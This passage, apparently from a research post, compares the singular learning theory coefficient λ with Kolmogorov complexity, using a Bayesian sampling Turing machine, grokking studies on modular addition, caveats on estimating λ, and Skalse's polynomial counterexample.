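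The additive constants in K are also a problem. A table of 128 bits has a K of at most 128 bits plus a constant, and in most languages a program that simulates a neural network is longer than 128 bits. The coding argument therefore gives no useful bound at this size. Mingard and colleagues note in their 2019 work on perceptrons that the bound has been proved rigorously only for the true K and only when K is large, and that theorists don't fully understand why it works so well for small systems. A stronger test would follow a family of functions as the number of inputs grows. Direct sampling could do this only for small numbers of inputs, because ten inputs already allow 2^1,024 functions, and all but the most common would be too rare to observe.

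## A Turing machine that samples from a Bayesian model

The Boolean experiments drew a network's weights at random and recorded which function the network computed. A Turing machine can also draw weights at random and then use them to generate data. Such a machine is one of the programs that contribute to the Solomonoff distribution M, the distribution of outputs from a universal machine fed with random bits. Troiani and Murfet use this fact to prove an upper bound on −log M in which λ is the coefficient of log n.

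### How the sampler works

The machine's only input is an endless stream of random bits, and it outputs an endless sequence of samples, each a string of b bits. If we join n real samples into a string z, we can ask how likely the machine is to write z by chance.

Ideally it would draw a weight setting w from the prior and then sample strings from the model at w. But a real number has infinitely many digits, so a machine that drew all of w first would never start writing. The sampler therefore draws only as many digits as it needs at each step. For a model with d parameters, which we can rescale to lie between 0 and 1, it works as follows:

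1. Start with the whole parameter space as the current cell.
2. Before writing string t, halve the cell along every axis, which gives 2^d smaller cells, and pick one with probability proportional to its prior mass. Repeat until the cell is small enough for step t.
3. Compute the model's probabilities at the centre of the cell, sample string t from them, and write it.
4. Keep the cell and go on to string t + 1.

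Because the machine keeps the same cell, all the strings come from nearly the same weight setting. If it drew a new cell for every string, each string would be an independent sample from the model's average prediction, and we could not use the output to measure how well any one setting fits the data.

Troiani and Murfet work through a model with two parameters and a uniform prior on the unit square. Each sample is one bit, which is 1 with probability (4 + w1 + w2)/16. The machine samples the first bit using the parameters at the centre of the square, where this probability is 5/16. Before the second bit, it picks one of the square's four quadrants. If it picks the top right one, the centre moves to (3/4, 3/4) and the probability rises to 11/32. Before the third bit, it narrows to a quadrant twice more, which leaves a square of side 1/8, and it uses the same square for the fourth bit. By the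 thousandth bit, the side is 2^(−19).

The construction requires the model's probabilities to change at a limited rate as the weights change and never fall below some fixed positive number. The machine must also be able to compute those probabilities and the prior mass of any cell.

### Keeping the rounding error bounded

The machine uses the centre of a cell in place of an exact weight setting, which introduces an error at every step. Let G be a bound on how fast the log-probability of any string changes as the weights move. Two settings in a cube of side 2^(−j) are at most √d · 2^(−j) apart, so their log-probabilities differ by at most G√d · 2^(−j). Before step t, the machine keeps splitting until this bound is at most 1/t².

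Now take any setting w and multiply together the probabilities it gives to the n strings in z. Compare the result with the product the machine uses when its cells contain w. The logarithms of the two products differ by at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² < π²/6 ≈ 1.645

so the products differ by a factor of at most e^(π²/6), or about 5.2. Averaged over the prior, the first product becomes Z_n, the probability that the model as a whole gives to the data. The second becomes P(z), the probability that the machine writes z. Therefore

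e^(−π²/6) · Z_n ≤ P(z) ≤ e^(π²/6) · Z_n

The error is at most 2.4 bits, however much data there is. This bound can be halved, because no point in a cube is further from the centre than half the diagonal.

P(z) is a Riemann sum for Z_n. Each cell contributes its prior mass multiplied by the probability of the data along the path to that cell.

Simpler schedules would not give the same result. With a fixed grid, the possible error would grow in proportion to n. With a tolerance of 1/t instead of 1/t², the errors could add up to about log n, which would raise the coefficient of log n from λ to λ + 1. A grid chosen in advance for n samples would be accurate enough, but the machine's code would then have to include n. As Marcus Hutter notes in *On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction*, most values of n have a Kolmogorov complexity of at least log₂ n bits, so including n would also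 add about 1 to the coefficient. Splitting cells during sampling lets one fixed machine work for every n.

The bound is just as strong when a model's predictions change very steeply with its weights. If G√d is 2^100, the machine makes 100 extra splits before the first string, and the total error stays within the same limit. The extra splits take time, but running time doesn't affect M.

### From the sampler to the bound

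Let ℓ be the length in bits of the sampler's code, including its description of the model. A universal machine fed with random bits reads this code first with probability 2^(−ℓ), and the rest of the random bits then drive the sampler. So

M(z) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) · P(z) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) · e^(−π²/6) · Z_n

and taking minus the logarithm gives

−log M(z) ≤ −log Z_n + ℓ log 2 + π²/6

This holds for every string z, including data that the model fits badly. The term −log Z_n is the free energy. If the samples are independent draws from one distribution and the model meets the conditions of Watanabe's theorem, we can substitute his formula:

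−log M(z) ≤ n · L_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded in probability

Clarke and Barron bounded the free energy of regular models in 1990. Relating such a bound to M requires constructing a machine that gives the data about the same probability as the model does. Troiani and Murfet construct one that also works for singular models. They say their main inspiration was the two-part code of Urdshals and colleagues, which first describes a distribution and then uses it to encode the data.

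The machine draws many more random digits than λ log n. In the two-parameter example, it uses 78 random bits to choose its cell by the millionth sample. λ can still appear in the bound because M adds up many programs. Each program consists of the sampler's code, the bits that chose the cells, and the bits that produced the strings. The last part accounts for the loss term, because a string to which the model gives probability 1/8 takes about three random bits to produce.

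Suppose the true probability of a 1 is 5/16. Every setting on the line w1 + w2 = 1 then fits perfectly, so λ = 1/2. Settings with an excess loss below one in a million fill a band around this line that covers about 2% of the square. Choosing one cell in the band takes 78 bits, so each choice contributes very little to M, but together the choices contribute as much as a single choice of about 5.6 bits. That 5.6-bit figure grows by half a bit each time n doubles.

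A similar bound applies to the shortest single program for the data z. The machine's probabilities are computable, so the coding argument for input–output maps gives z a code word of about 1 − log₂ P(z) bits. A program can decode this word if it also contains n, which can add slightly more than log₂ n bits.

### What the bound compresses

The theorem limits the length of a description of the data. Suppose each sample is one bit, the best setting has a loss of 0.5 bits per sample, and λ = 10. Suppose also that the sampler and the model's description take 5,000 bits. If we ignore the smaller terms, the bound has three parts:

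| Samples | Loss term, in bits | λ log₂ n | Sampler and model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 199 | 5,000 |
| 1,000,000,000 | 500,000,000 | 299 | 5,000 |

With a thousand samples, the bound is useless because it is longer than the data. With a million, it is about half the length of the data, and λ accounts for only 0.04% of the bound.

The λ term wouldn't reach 5,000 bits until there were 2^500 samples. When λ is this low, the length of the model's description matters more for any realistic amount of data. For a large network, the λ term is likely to matter more. A few thousand bits of code can describe an architecture with billions of weights, and with λ = 10,000 the λ term is about 100,000 bits at a thousand samples.

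None of this implies that the learned function has a short program. For the linear model whose single weight has a million random digits, the λ term at a million samples is about ten bits. The samples provide roughly that much information about the weight, and the remaining digits have no noticeable effect on the data.

A complicated function can also be part of the model's description. Suppose a model has a fixed table of a million random bits and one adjustable weight. Its λ is at most 1/2 whatever the table contains, because the table is part of ℓ.

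The theorem also gives only an upper bound on −log M. Because M includes samplers for every computable model, along with every other kind of program, −log M can be far below the free energy of any particular model. The gap is large for the linear network that learned to copy 100 numbers, if we round its inputs and outputs to finite strings so that the theorem applies. Its λ is 5,000, so its λ term is about 100,000 bits at a million samples. But a model with the copying rule built in fits the data equally well, has a short description, and has no λ term because it has no adjustable weights. A high λ therefore doesn't show that the data are complex.

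The log n term can be loose even without a better model. In *Optimality of Universal Bayesian Sequence Prediction for General Loss and Alphabet*, Hutter notes that if the true parameters are computable, a bound that doesn't grow with n also applies. If the true parameters take 150 bits to describe and λ = 10, then λ log₂ n exceeds 150 bits after about 33,000 samples, and describing the parameters exactly gives the better bound from then on. The constant bound isn't available if the true parameters have no finite description.

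Computers store weights with finite precision, so a stored setting of the weights always has a finite description. But with fewer than 4^f samples, writing out every weight at f bits takes more bits than the λ term, so a finite description improves on that term only if the weights follow some rule that makes them shorter to describe.

### The cost of refining a rough solution

In comments on *Proof idea*, Murfet estimates that refining a rough weight setting from a loss tolerance of ε to a smaller tolerance η takes about λ log₂(ε/η) bits, or λ bits each time the tolerance is halved.

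For the one-parameter loss ΔL = w⁴, λ is 1/4, so halving the tolerance four times should take one bit. This reduces the tolerance sixteenfold, which halves the interval of good settings around zero. One bit is enough if it encodes whether to move the rough setting up or down by a quarter of the old interval's length. Moving a setting down if it is in the upper half of the old interval, and up if it is in the lower half, always puts it in the new interval.

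The number of bits needed to find the rough setting, which was omitted, can differ enormously between solutions with the same λ. A million-bit program packed into one weight needs about a million bits. The million-digit weight in the linear model also has λ = 1/2 but needs only a few bits, because its first few digits already give a good approximation.

Troiani and Murfet's bound includes this term in its bounded remainder, because the sampler starts with the whole parameter space and must choose every digit.

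Decoding the refinement also requires information about the shape of the good region. If ΔL = w1² and w2 is free, for example, the decoder must assign the extra digits to w1. A program that can compute the loss can determine the shape, but it could also search through all settings in order until it finds one with an excess loss below η, which would require no rough setting or refinement bits. So λ log₂(ε/η) is an upper bound, and it may be very loose for a decoder that can compute the loss.

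### λ as the scaling exponent of a tree

The sampler's choices form a tree. The whole parameter space is the root, each cell branches into the smaller cells inside it, and every infinite path leads to a single weight setting. Troiani and Murfet compare their tree with a pruned tree of the same kind in *Learning coefficients, fractals, and trees in parameter space* (Hennick and Dellago, 2026). For a threshold t, the pruned tree leaves out every cell that contains no setting with an excess loss below t.

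If a random walker starts at the root and picks branches according to the prior, the probability of never leaving the pruned tree equals the prior mass of the settings with excess loss below t. Hennick and Dellago prove that λ is the scaling exponent of this probability:

λ = the limit, as t goes to zero, of log(probability of staying on the tree) / log t

For a single weight w between 0 and 1 with ΔL = w², the good settings at t = 2^(−8) are those below 1/16. To stay on the tree, the walker must take the lower branch four times in a row, which has probability 2^(−4). Every path after that stays on the tree. At t = 2^(−16), the walker must take the lower branch eight times. With ΔL = w⁴, it needs only two lower branches at t = 2^(−8) and four at t = 2^(−16). In these examples, λ is the number of forced choices added each time the threshold halves, which is 1/2 for w² and 1/4 for w⁴.

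The tree also illustrates the λ term in the bound. When t = 1/n, the walker stays on the tree with probability about n^(−λ), and the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability is λ log₂ n.

Scaling laws like this define the dimensions of fractals. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) describes the local learning coefficient λ as effectively a mass dimension, which measures how the mass inside a ball changes with the ball's radius. Here the loss tolerance replaces the radius. The paper compares this to lowering the water level in a basin and tracking the volume of water that remains.

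λ isn't the dimension of the set of perfect settings, however, since w² and w⁴ have the same single perfect setting. The limit can also converge slowly. For ΔL = w1²w2² with both weights between 0 and 1, λ is 1/2, but the ratio in the formula is only about 0.35 at t = 2^(−20), roughly one in a million. Even at t = 2^(−200) it has only reached 0.47. The cause is the logarithmic factor that comes with a multiplicity of 2, so counting cells at any practical threshold would make this loss look more degenerate than it is.

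## Memorising and algorithmic solutions to modular addition

Modular addition means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number p. If p = 113, for example, 60 + 70 gives 17. A network can solve this task with something like a long table or with a short rule, and researchers have estimated λ for both kinds of solution. They can also compare how λ and program length grow with p.

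Each input is a whole number from 0 to p − 1, so there are p² possible input pairs. Researchers usually train a network on a random share of the pairs and test it on the rest. The network soon answers all the training pairs correctly but does no better than chance on the others. Much later, its test accuracy suddenly rises to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking" and usually explain it as a switch from memorising the answers to computing them.

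### Adding numbers as angles

To compute the answers, the network treats each number as an angle. For a chosen frequency k, the number a becomes the angle 2πka/p. Whole turns make no difference to an angle, just as multiples of p make no difference in modular addition. The network works out the sine and cosine of the combined angle for a and b, then gives each possible answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

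With only one frequency, the correct answer scores 1, but some wrong answers come very close. For p = 113, the best wrong answer scores 0.998. The network therefore adds up the scores for several frequencies, because only the correct answer scores high on all of them. With all 56 frequencies, the correct answer scores 56 and every other answer scores −1/2.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this Fourier algorithm in a one-layer transformer. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, derived explicit weights that implement it in a two-layer network. When a hidden unit in such a network adds a wave in a to a wave in b and squares the sum, the result contains the product of the two waves, which contains a wave in a + b. Other units with shifted waves cancel the unwanted terms.

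Trained networks differ in which frequencies they use and how individual units respond. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) treats these differences as variations on one abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem shows how a number can be identified from its remainders when divided by several different numbers. Similarly, each frequency in the network only narrows down the answer, so the network has to combine frequencies to determine it.

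### The length of each program

For p = 113 there are 12,769 pairs, and each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits. A list of all the answers therefore takes about 87,000 bits, and a list for a training set of 30% of the pairs takes about 26,000.

A program that adds the numbers and takes the remainder needs only a few dozen bits, including about seven for p itself. Doubling p adds one bit to this program but makes the list more than four times as long. A program that follows the Fourier algorithm also has to record its frequencies, but specifying five of the 56 possible frequencies takes only 22 bits.

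DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, point out that a lookup table achieves no compression, since it is as long as the answers it stores. Nanda and colleagues similarly say that the complexity of memorising grows with the training set, while that of the general solution stays constant.

However, the list is only an upper bound on K for a memorising network. The addition rule is the shortest program that fits the training pairs, so any extra length must come from the network's answers to the other pairs. If it answered 0 to all of them, a program could reproduce its answers using the rule and about 11,000 bits to record which pairs were in the training set. If its other answers followed no pattern, listing them could take another 61,000 bits.

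The figures for a memorising network assume that the training set and starting weights were chosen truly at random. If a pseudo-random generator chose them, the training script and its seed together form a program that produces the finished network, and that program hardly gets longer as p grows.

Two studies have tracked compressibility during training. DeMoss and colleagues simplified each network's weights as far as they could without changing the loss by more than a set amount, compressed them, and used the compressed file's size as an upper bound on program length. With regularisation, which penalises or limits complicated weights, the file grew as the network memorised and shrank as it generalised. Without regularisation, the file stayed large and the network never generalised.

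In *Grokking*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a 48-layer transformer with p = 97. They rounded its weights to four levels, cut the weight matrices into 4 × 4 blocks, and scored each block by how rarely small Turing machines print it. The total score stayed high while the network memorised, then fell sharply between 1,000 and 10,000 training steps. This score can detect repeated blocks and patterns within a block, but it can miss larger patterns. Zhang and colleagues connect the fall to singular learning theory, but the "geometric complexity" in their plots measures how concentrated a distribution is and does not estimate λ.

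### Estimates for addition and for random tables

A random table makes a cleaner comparison, because almost no random table has a program much shorter than itself. Panickssery and Vaintrob (*Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, 2023) used the estimator of Lau and colleagues to estimate λ for networks trained on addition and for networks trained on random tables. The networks had about 500 to 8,000 neurons.

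For addition, the estimates rose almost linearly with p and were about 8p. For random tables in which the order of the inputs doesn't matter, they were about 0.8p² plus a constant. The networks had trained on 80% of the pairs, so 0.8p² is the number of training examples. Panickssery and Vaintrob trusted the pattern for random tables most when p was between 5 and 25, because the networks had difficulty memorising larger tables completely.

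The table below compares the two fits, leaving out the constant, with the lengths of the shortest programs. The last row extends the fits far beyond the measured range.

| p | λ for addition, 8p | λ for a random table, 0.8p² | Program for addition, in bits | Program for a random table, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 104 | 135 | a few dozen | 340 |
| 23 | 184 | 423 | a few dozen | 1,200 |
| 113 | 904 | 10,215 | a few dozen | 44,000 |

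In every row the random table has both the higher λ and the longer program, so the order matches. (The two fits cross at p = 10, below which the random table would have the lower λ, but the omitted constant matters most for such small tables.)

Between p = 13 and p = 113, λ for modular addition grows almost ninefold, while the program gets only about three bits longer. For random tables, λ and program length grow at nearly the same rate, differing only by the factor of log p for writing down each answer. λ therefore tracks program length when the table follows no rule, as it did for random matrices, but greatly overstates it when there is a rule.

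Converting λ to bits leads to the same conclusion. With 3,831 training examples (30% of the pairs for p = 113), the λ of 904 for addition corresponds to λ log₂ n, or about 10,800 bits, which is more than a hundred times the length of the rule. If the λ of a memorising network again equalled the number of training examples, it would correspond to about 45,600 bits, less than twice the length of the 26,000-bit list.

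The agreement with theory is also looser than it first appears. Panickssery and Vaintrob calculate that a network of this kind needs at least 4p effective parameters to solve modular addition, and they describe their estimates as about twice the theoretical value. They write the exponent in the volume law as d/2 and call d the learning coefficient. Here the learning coefficient λ is the whole exponent, so 4p effective parameters give λ = 2p. Watanabe's estimator returns λ directly, so if they applied it unchanged, their estimates were about four times the theoretical value. The match for random tables would then imply two effective parameters per training example instead of one.

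Panickssery and Vaintrob suggest that part of the gap arises because the trained networks contain several circuits, each of which adds numbers using its own frequency. For p = 53, networks with four to seven circuits had estimates within about 10% of one another. If any one circuit were enough to solve the task, the loss would resemble the cross-shaped loss w1²w2², where a second factor leaves λ unchanged. If the network needed every circuit, their contributions to λ would add up. Panickssery and Vaintrob prefer an explanation like the first, but they note that several circuits together achieve a much lower loss than it predicts. They expect the number of circuits to make no difference only when regularisation is neither too strong nor too weak.

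### Why λ grows with p

These networks receive each number as a separate symbol. In the usual one-hot encoding, the number 5 is a list of zeros with a single 1 in the position for 5. Nothing in this list indicates that 5 comes between 4 and 6, so the network has to learn each number's position on the circle separately, using weights that no other number shares. We should therefore expect λ to grow at least in proportion to p.

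In *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares*, Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show that the network depends little on the ordinary order of the numbers. They shuffled the names of the rows, columns and answers in the addition table for p = 97. In 30 runs on ten shuffled tables, every network memorised and then generalised, with a median test accuracy of 100%. They also trained 24 networks on tables built from random matchings, in which every answer appears once in each row and column, as in addition. Those networks fitted the training pairs but scored below 0.14% on the rest.

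Shuffling the names only permutes rows of the network's input and output weights, so all volumes, and hence λ, stay the same. The program gets longer, because it must record three arbitrary orderings as well as the addition rule. For p = 113 this takes about 1,800 bits, compared with a few dozen for ordinary addition. The length of the shuffled program grows roughly as p log p, which is much closer to the growth of λ. Even for ordinary addition, λ in effect includes the complexity of recording arbitrary names, which the ordinary program doesn't need.

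Most of this complexity disappears if the inputs already lie on a circle. In *Algebraic Representability as the Limiting Regime of Grokking*, Kam, Cadet and colleagues (2026) studied networks that receive each number as a point on the unit circle in the complex plane. Each hidden unit raises a weighted sum of the two inputs to the power k. The output is then a combination of k + 1 fixed waves, whatever the network's width.

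Plain addition requires k = 2, so the output depends on three complex coefficients. With a squared loss averaged over all pairs, the excess loss is a sum of six squares, one for the real part and one for the imaginary part of each coefficient. Therefore λ is 3 for every p.

Kam and colleagues also let the network learn the points, which it stores in a table of p complex numbers for each of the two inputs. The same kind of count then gives λ = 2p + 1, or 195 for their p = 97. The network still computes modular addition, and nearly all the extra λ comes from the two learned tables, though a program could generate their entries in a loop.

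In the version with fixed points, no memorising solution competes with the algorithmic one, because the network can't represent an arbitrary table. In 585 runs on 39 tasks, a network either learned the training and test pairs at almost the same time or failed on both. A study of grokking needs an architecture flexible enough to memorise, and here that flexibility comes with a λ that grows with p.

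With one-hot inputs, a single program can handle every p by inferring p from the input's length, so modular addition appears to break the guarantee from K to λ in the same way as the identity matrix.

### Ranking the two solutions

In *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins*, Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026) set out to rank the memorising and generalising solutions directly. A basin is a region of low loss around a solution. Their networks take one-hot inputs, have one layer of K hidden units that square their inputs, and use a squared-error loss.

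For the memorising basin, they assume that training changes only the output weights and leaves the hidden weights at their random starting values. They derive a λ between p(2p − 1)/2 and pK/2. The upper value applies if K is less than about p², because squared units can then produce K independent patterns over the input pairs, each with p output weights to set.

In the generalising basin, all the weights are trained. Each unit has 2p incoming weights, p outgoing weights and one rescaling that leaves the network's function unchanged. If the units' weights otherwise have no special relations, λ = K(3p − 1)/2.

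Their main experiment used p = 53 and K = 1,024. The formulas give a λ of 27,136 for the memorising solution and 80,896 for the generalising one, so the solution with the short program has a λ about three times as high. Cullen and colleagues allow that a trained network may effectively use fewer distinct units, but a generalising network would have to use fewer than 344 to have the lower λ. Even that threshold ignores the spare units, which can add to λ here as they did in tanh networks.

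The comparison also freezes the hidden weights in only one of the two solutions. A λ of 80,896 is too high for these data. The network produces 53 outputs for each of 2,809 pairs, or 148,877 numbers. For a solution in general position, λ is half the number of independent ways to change those outputs, so it can't exceed about 74,400.

The limit on λ is even lower for the training loss, about 29,800 for a solution in general position, because the training set contained only 40% of the pairs. With all the weights free, a memorising solution with random-looking hidden weights has a λ in the narrow range between 27,136 and this limit, and so would a generalising solution with equally unstructured hidden weights. A generalising solution can have a clearly lower λ only if its weights have special structure, such as groups of units that share a frequency, and the general formula does not cover such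 cases.

The measurements rank the two kinds of solution more clearly than the formulas do. Cullen and colleagues trained networks from 100 random starts and estimated the LLC on the training loss throughout training. On average, the estimate peaked after the network had memorised the training set, then fell as test accuracy improved. This agrees with the rise and fall in compressed size that DeMoss and colleagues found. After test accuracy levelled off, the LLC kept falling while the average curvature of the loss began to rise, so the estimate wasn't simply following curvature.

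The final estimates grew linearly with p and with the number of hidden units, although networks of every width learned modular addition. Panickssery and Vaintrob, using a different architecture, had found only a slight increase with network size. The growth with p doesn't distinguish the algorithmic solution from memorisation either, because the memorising formula pK/2 is also linear in p at a fixed width.

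Cullen and colleagues explain grokking by the Bayesian preference for a lower λ. But that preference strengthens with more samples, whereas grokking happens over time on a fixed training set. They acknowledge that their analysis doesn't directly describe gradient descent. The unregularised networks in DeMoss and colleagues' experiments also pose a problem for this explanation, because training didn't find the general solution even though it may have had a lower λ.

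The learning rate can also determine which solution training finds. In *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking*, Tian (2025) trained networks on 20% of the pairs for p = 127. At learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 the networks learned Fourier solutions, but at 0.005 they learned solutions that did not generalise. In Cullen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, higher learning rates shortened the delay before generalisation and lowered the peak LLC. A solution's λ doesn't depend on the learning rate, so λ alone can't predict which solution training will find.

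### What the estimates leave uncertain

The sampler's settings can affect the LLC estimate more than the difference between the solutions does. When Cullen and colleagues estimated the LLC of the same trained network with different settings, the results varied by orders of magnitude. They therefore compare only estimates made with the same settings and don't treat them as absolute values. For their main results they used a step size of 0.0001, a localisation strength of 5, and three chains with 600 recorded steps each. They set β to 30/n, which is about a fifth of the usual 1/log n for their 1,123 training pairs and lets the sampler move further from the trained weights.

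Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, used the same p and share of training pairs, with a step size of 0.003, a localisation strength of 5 and 500 steps. Of 500 networks, 168 grokked. Lakkapragada estimated the LLC of each of these before and after the change and tested whether the difference in free energy predicted how long the change took. The relationship was weak. The test is also hard to interpret, because the hypothesis's formula and verbal description imply slopes of opposite sign, and the observed slope agrees only with the description.

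The same paper checks the estimator on models with a known λ. For linear networks of limited rank, the fitted curve was about 13% below the exact formula. For polynomials of high degree, the estimates were below half the number of coefficients. Lakkapragada's explanation is that different coefficients can give the same function on a short interval of inputs, but a polynomial's values on any interval determine all its coefficients. A likelier explanation is that high powers are close to zero over most of the interval, so changes to their coefficients barely affect the sampler. Estimates for modular addition could also miss weights that matter only slightly.

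The choice of loss also affects what an LLC estimate means. A memorising network is wrong on most unseen pairs, so it isn't at a minimum of the loss averaged over all p² pairs, and its LLC is defined only for the training loss. Both the memorising and algorithmic solutions can be perfect on the training loss, but weights that matter only for unseen pairs can change without affecting that loss, so they don't add to the LLC.

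Many grokking experiments use cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. No finite weights bring this loss to zero, because larger scores always reduce it further. Watanabe's formula assumes that some setting of the weights reaches the minimum, so the estimate can depend on how far training has pushed the weights. Panickssery and Vaintrob found their estimates less noisy when training had nearly converged, and less reliable for primes above 50, where the final loss was higher.

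Weight decay stops the weights from growing indefinitely, but it leaves the loss slightly above its minimum. A sampler that measures only the loss can then find lower values nearby, which reduces the estimate of λ and can even make it negative. If the sampler includes the penalty in the loss, every weight that was free gains a quadratic penalty term and adds 1/2 to λ.

Estimates made during training have a similar weakness, because the network has not yet reached a minimum. Panickssery and Vaintrob tried to keep the sampler from moving to lower loss by allowing only steps at right angles to the gradient. Their estimates then closely followed the test loss, even though the sampler used only training data. A reader of *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition* was not convinced that the estimates showed when generalisation began, because the falling training loss could explain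 why they rose.

During the switch, a network may also contain both solutions. Nanda and colleagues describe a final cleanup phase in which weight decay removes the memorising weights after the general solution has formed. An estimate made before the cleanup measures the whole network, so we can't assign it to either solution. If each solution could fit the training pairs alone, λ might be close to the lower of their two values. If the network relied on both, their values could add up. The LLC could therefore fall because the memorising weights are gone, even if the λ of the general solution has not changed.

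Lakkapragada reports in a footnote, without figures, that a network that memorised its data had a lower estimated LLC than a model that generalised. On a regression task with sine waves, a wide ReLU network memorised the data, while a linear model with sine and cosine inputs generalised. Lakkapragada attributes the ReLU network's lower estimate to its many singularities. The two models had different architectures, so the result doesn't rank two solutions within one network, but it does show that a low LLC can reflect the redundancy of an architecture rather than the simplicity of what the network has learned.

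## Functions and parametrisations that reverse the order

If a low λ can come from an architecture's redundancy, one could try to design a model whose redundancy favours the wrong functions. Joar Skalse tried this with polynomials in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). He also worked on the perceptron proof described earlier, and he doubts that singular learning theory explains why neural networks generalise.

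### Skalse's polynomials

Skalse's model has 15 parameters and computes

f(x) = θ1 + θ2θ3·x + θ4θ5θ6·x² + θ7θ8θ9θ10·x³ + θ11θ12θ13θ14θ15·x⁴

The model in Skalse's example can represent any polynomial of degree four or less. Suppose the only data point is (1, 1). The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit it. Skalse considers the constant the better guess because it is simpler. He argues that x⁴ has the lower λ, because the parameters near it can move in more directions without changing the function. A Bayesian learner would then favour the more complicated solution. He concludes that low λ and low complexity have no necessary connection.

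The conclusion is correct, but the example doesn't support it. Suppose first that the data contain at least five different inputs, enough to determine all five coefficients. The excess loss is then a sum of squared errors in the coefficients, up to constant factors. No two coefficients share a parameter, so their contributions to λ add. A coefficient that should be 1 imposes one constraint, and a coefficient that should be zero requires a product of parameters to vanish, as in the cross-shaped loss w1²w2². Both kinds contribute 1/2, so λ is 5/2 for every polynomial in the model, and only the multiplicity m varies.

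| Correct function | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5/2 | 11 |
| x | 5/2 | 10 |
| x² | 5/2 | 9 |
| x³ | 5/2 | 8 |
| x⁴ | 5/2 | 7 |

A higher m means a larger volume at small tolerances, so the remaining difference favours the constant. If each parameter is drawn uniformly from −2 to 2, settings with every coefficient within 0.01 of its target are about 50 times as common for the constant as for x⁴, because a product of five numbers is near 0 far more often than near 1.

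With Skalse's single data point, the coefficients only have to add up to 1. Changing θ1 always changes that sum, so the perfect settings form a smooth surface on which λ is 1/2 everywhere, and the constant and x⁴ tie again. Scaling the example up to 500,000 parameters and 50,000 data points, as Skalse suggests, would not break the tie. With the same pattern of products, the polynomial would have about a thousand coefficients, and λ would be about 500 for every target.

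A model with one parameter does what Skalse wanted:

f(x) = u + (1 − u)·x⁴ − u³(1 − u)

Setting the parameter u to 0 gives x⁴, and setting it to 1 gives the constant 1. At x = 1 the prediction is wrong by u³(1 − u), so both functions are exactly right there, and the excess loss is proportional to u⁶(1 − u)². This makes λ equal to 1/6 at x⁴ and 1/2 at the constant. After a thousand noisy samples at x = 1, the posterior mass near x⁴ is about ten times larger, ignoring constants, although x⁴ takes a longer program than the constant. So a lower λ needn't mean a shorter program, even when two solutions fit the data equally well. An ordinary network is unlikely to contain this formula, which was chosen only to make the loss flat at x⁴.

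Refuting either guarantee requires a growing family of functions, and Skalse's map provides one. If the highest power is D and the data determine every coefficient, λ is (D + 1)/2 for every target, including the constant 1. As D increases, the constant's λ grows without limit while its program stays the same, so a short program doesn't guarantee a low λ. At a fixed precision, a low λ still guarantees a low K, because storing D + 1 coefficients at b bits each takes 2λb bits.

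### Murfet's reply

In the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Murfet said he wasn't sure which of Skalse's functions had the lower λ. He granted that some model must reverse the order, and said this is consistent with the theory. He described λ as a measure of how hard it is to refine an almost correct parameter setting, as he did again in later comments on *Proof idea*. One can build a model in which refinement is hard near the zero function and easy near x², although the zero function has the shorter program.

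Murfet also thinks the theory comes close to explaining how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, but he said it doesn't explain why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism. Murfet accepted that some introductory posts had misled readers on this point. One of them treated complex singularities, simpler functions and better generalisation as equivalent.

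So they hardly disagree about λ and K, but they still disagree about which research is most useful. Murfet points to a formula of Watanabe's for the average error on new data:

L₀ + (λ + ν)/n

where L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution, and ν, the singular fluctuation, is a second quantity that depends on the model and the data. The open question then becomes why L₀, λ and ν are low for neural networks on real data. Skalse accepts that this is progress, but he expects more from studying the parameter-function map directly, as the experiments with random weights did.

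Skalse also argues that singular learning theory leaves out the prior and the parameter-function map. The general theorems do leave them out, since they hold for many models, and so they can't identify the functions that neural networks favour. But λ depends on both. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) defines λ for a given model, true distribution and prior, and the values for Skalse's polynomials came directly from his map.

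Skalse agrees that his example is artificial, but thinks low λ is almost certainly associated with simplicity in neural networks. One commenter suggests that networks might differ from Skalse's polynomial model because every parameter setting of that model has the same symmetries, whereas a ReLU network can gain symmetries when its function becomes simpler. For example, when two neighbouring straight pieces of the network's output line up, the kink between them disappears, and the position where they meet can vary without changing the function.

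Skalse also objects that the theorems describe the limit of infinite data. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* develops this objection for a tanh network with one input and 128 hidden units learning the zero function. The post gives the limiting λ as 64, half the number of outgoing weights. It argues that estimates could reach 64 only after an astronomical number of samples, because most ways the output can differ from zero barely affect the loss. In a sampling experiment, the estimate rose roughly as the square of log n.

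However, Aoyagi's formula for spare tanh units gives a limit of about 5.7, because the units can cancel each other's effects. The gap between this limit and realistic estimates is therefore much smaller than assumed in the post. The experiment still shows that an estimate can depend heavily on the number of samples, even for a function with one of the shortest possible programs.

### Cubing a weight

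λ can also change when the set of functions stays exactly the same. Suppose a model predicts wx and the correct output is always zero. The excess loss is proportional to w², so λ = 1/2. Now replace w with u³. Every real number has exactly one real cube root, so the new model computes the same functions, each from exactly one setting. But the excess loss is now proportional to u⁶, so λ = 1/6. With weights between −1 and 1, and taking the excess loss to be exactly w² or u⁶, the share of settings with an excess loss below one in a million rises from 0.1% to 10%.

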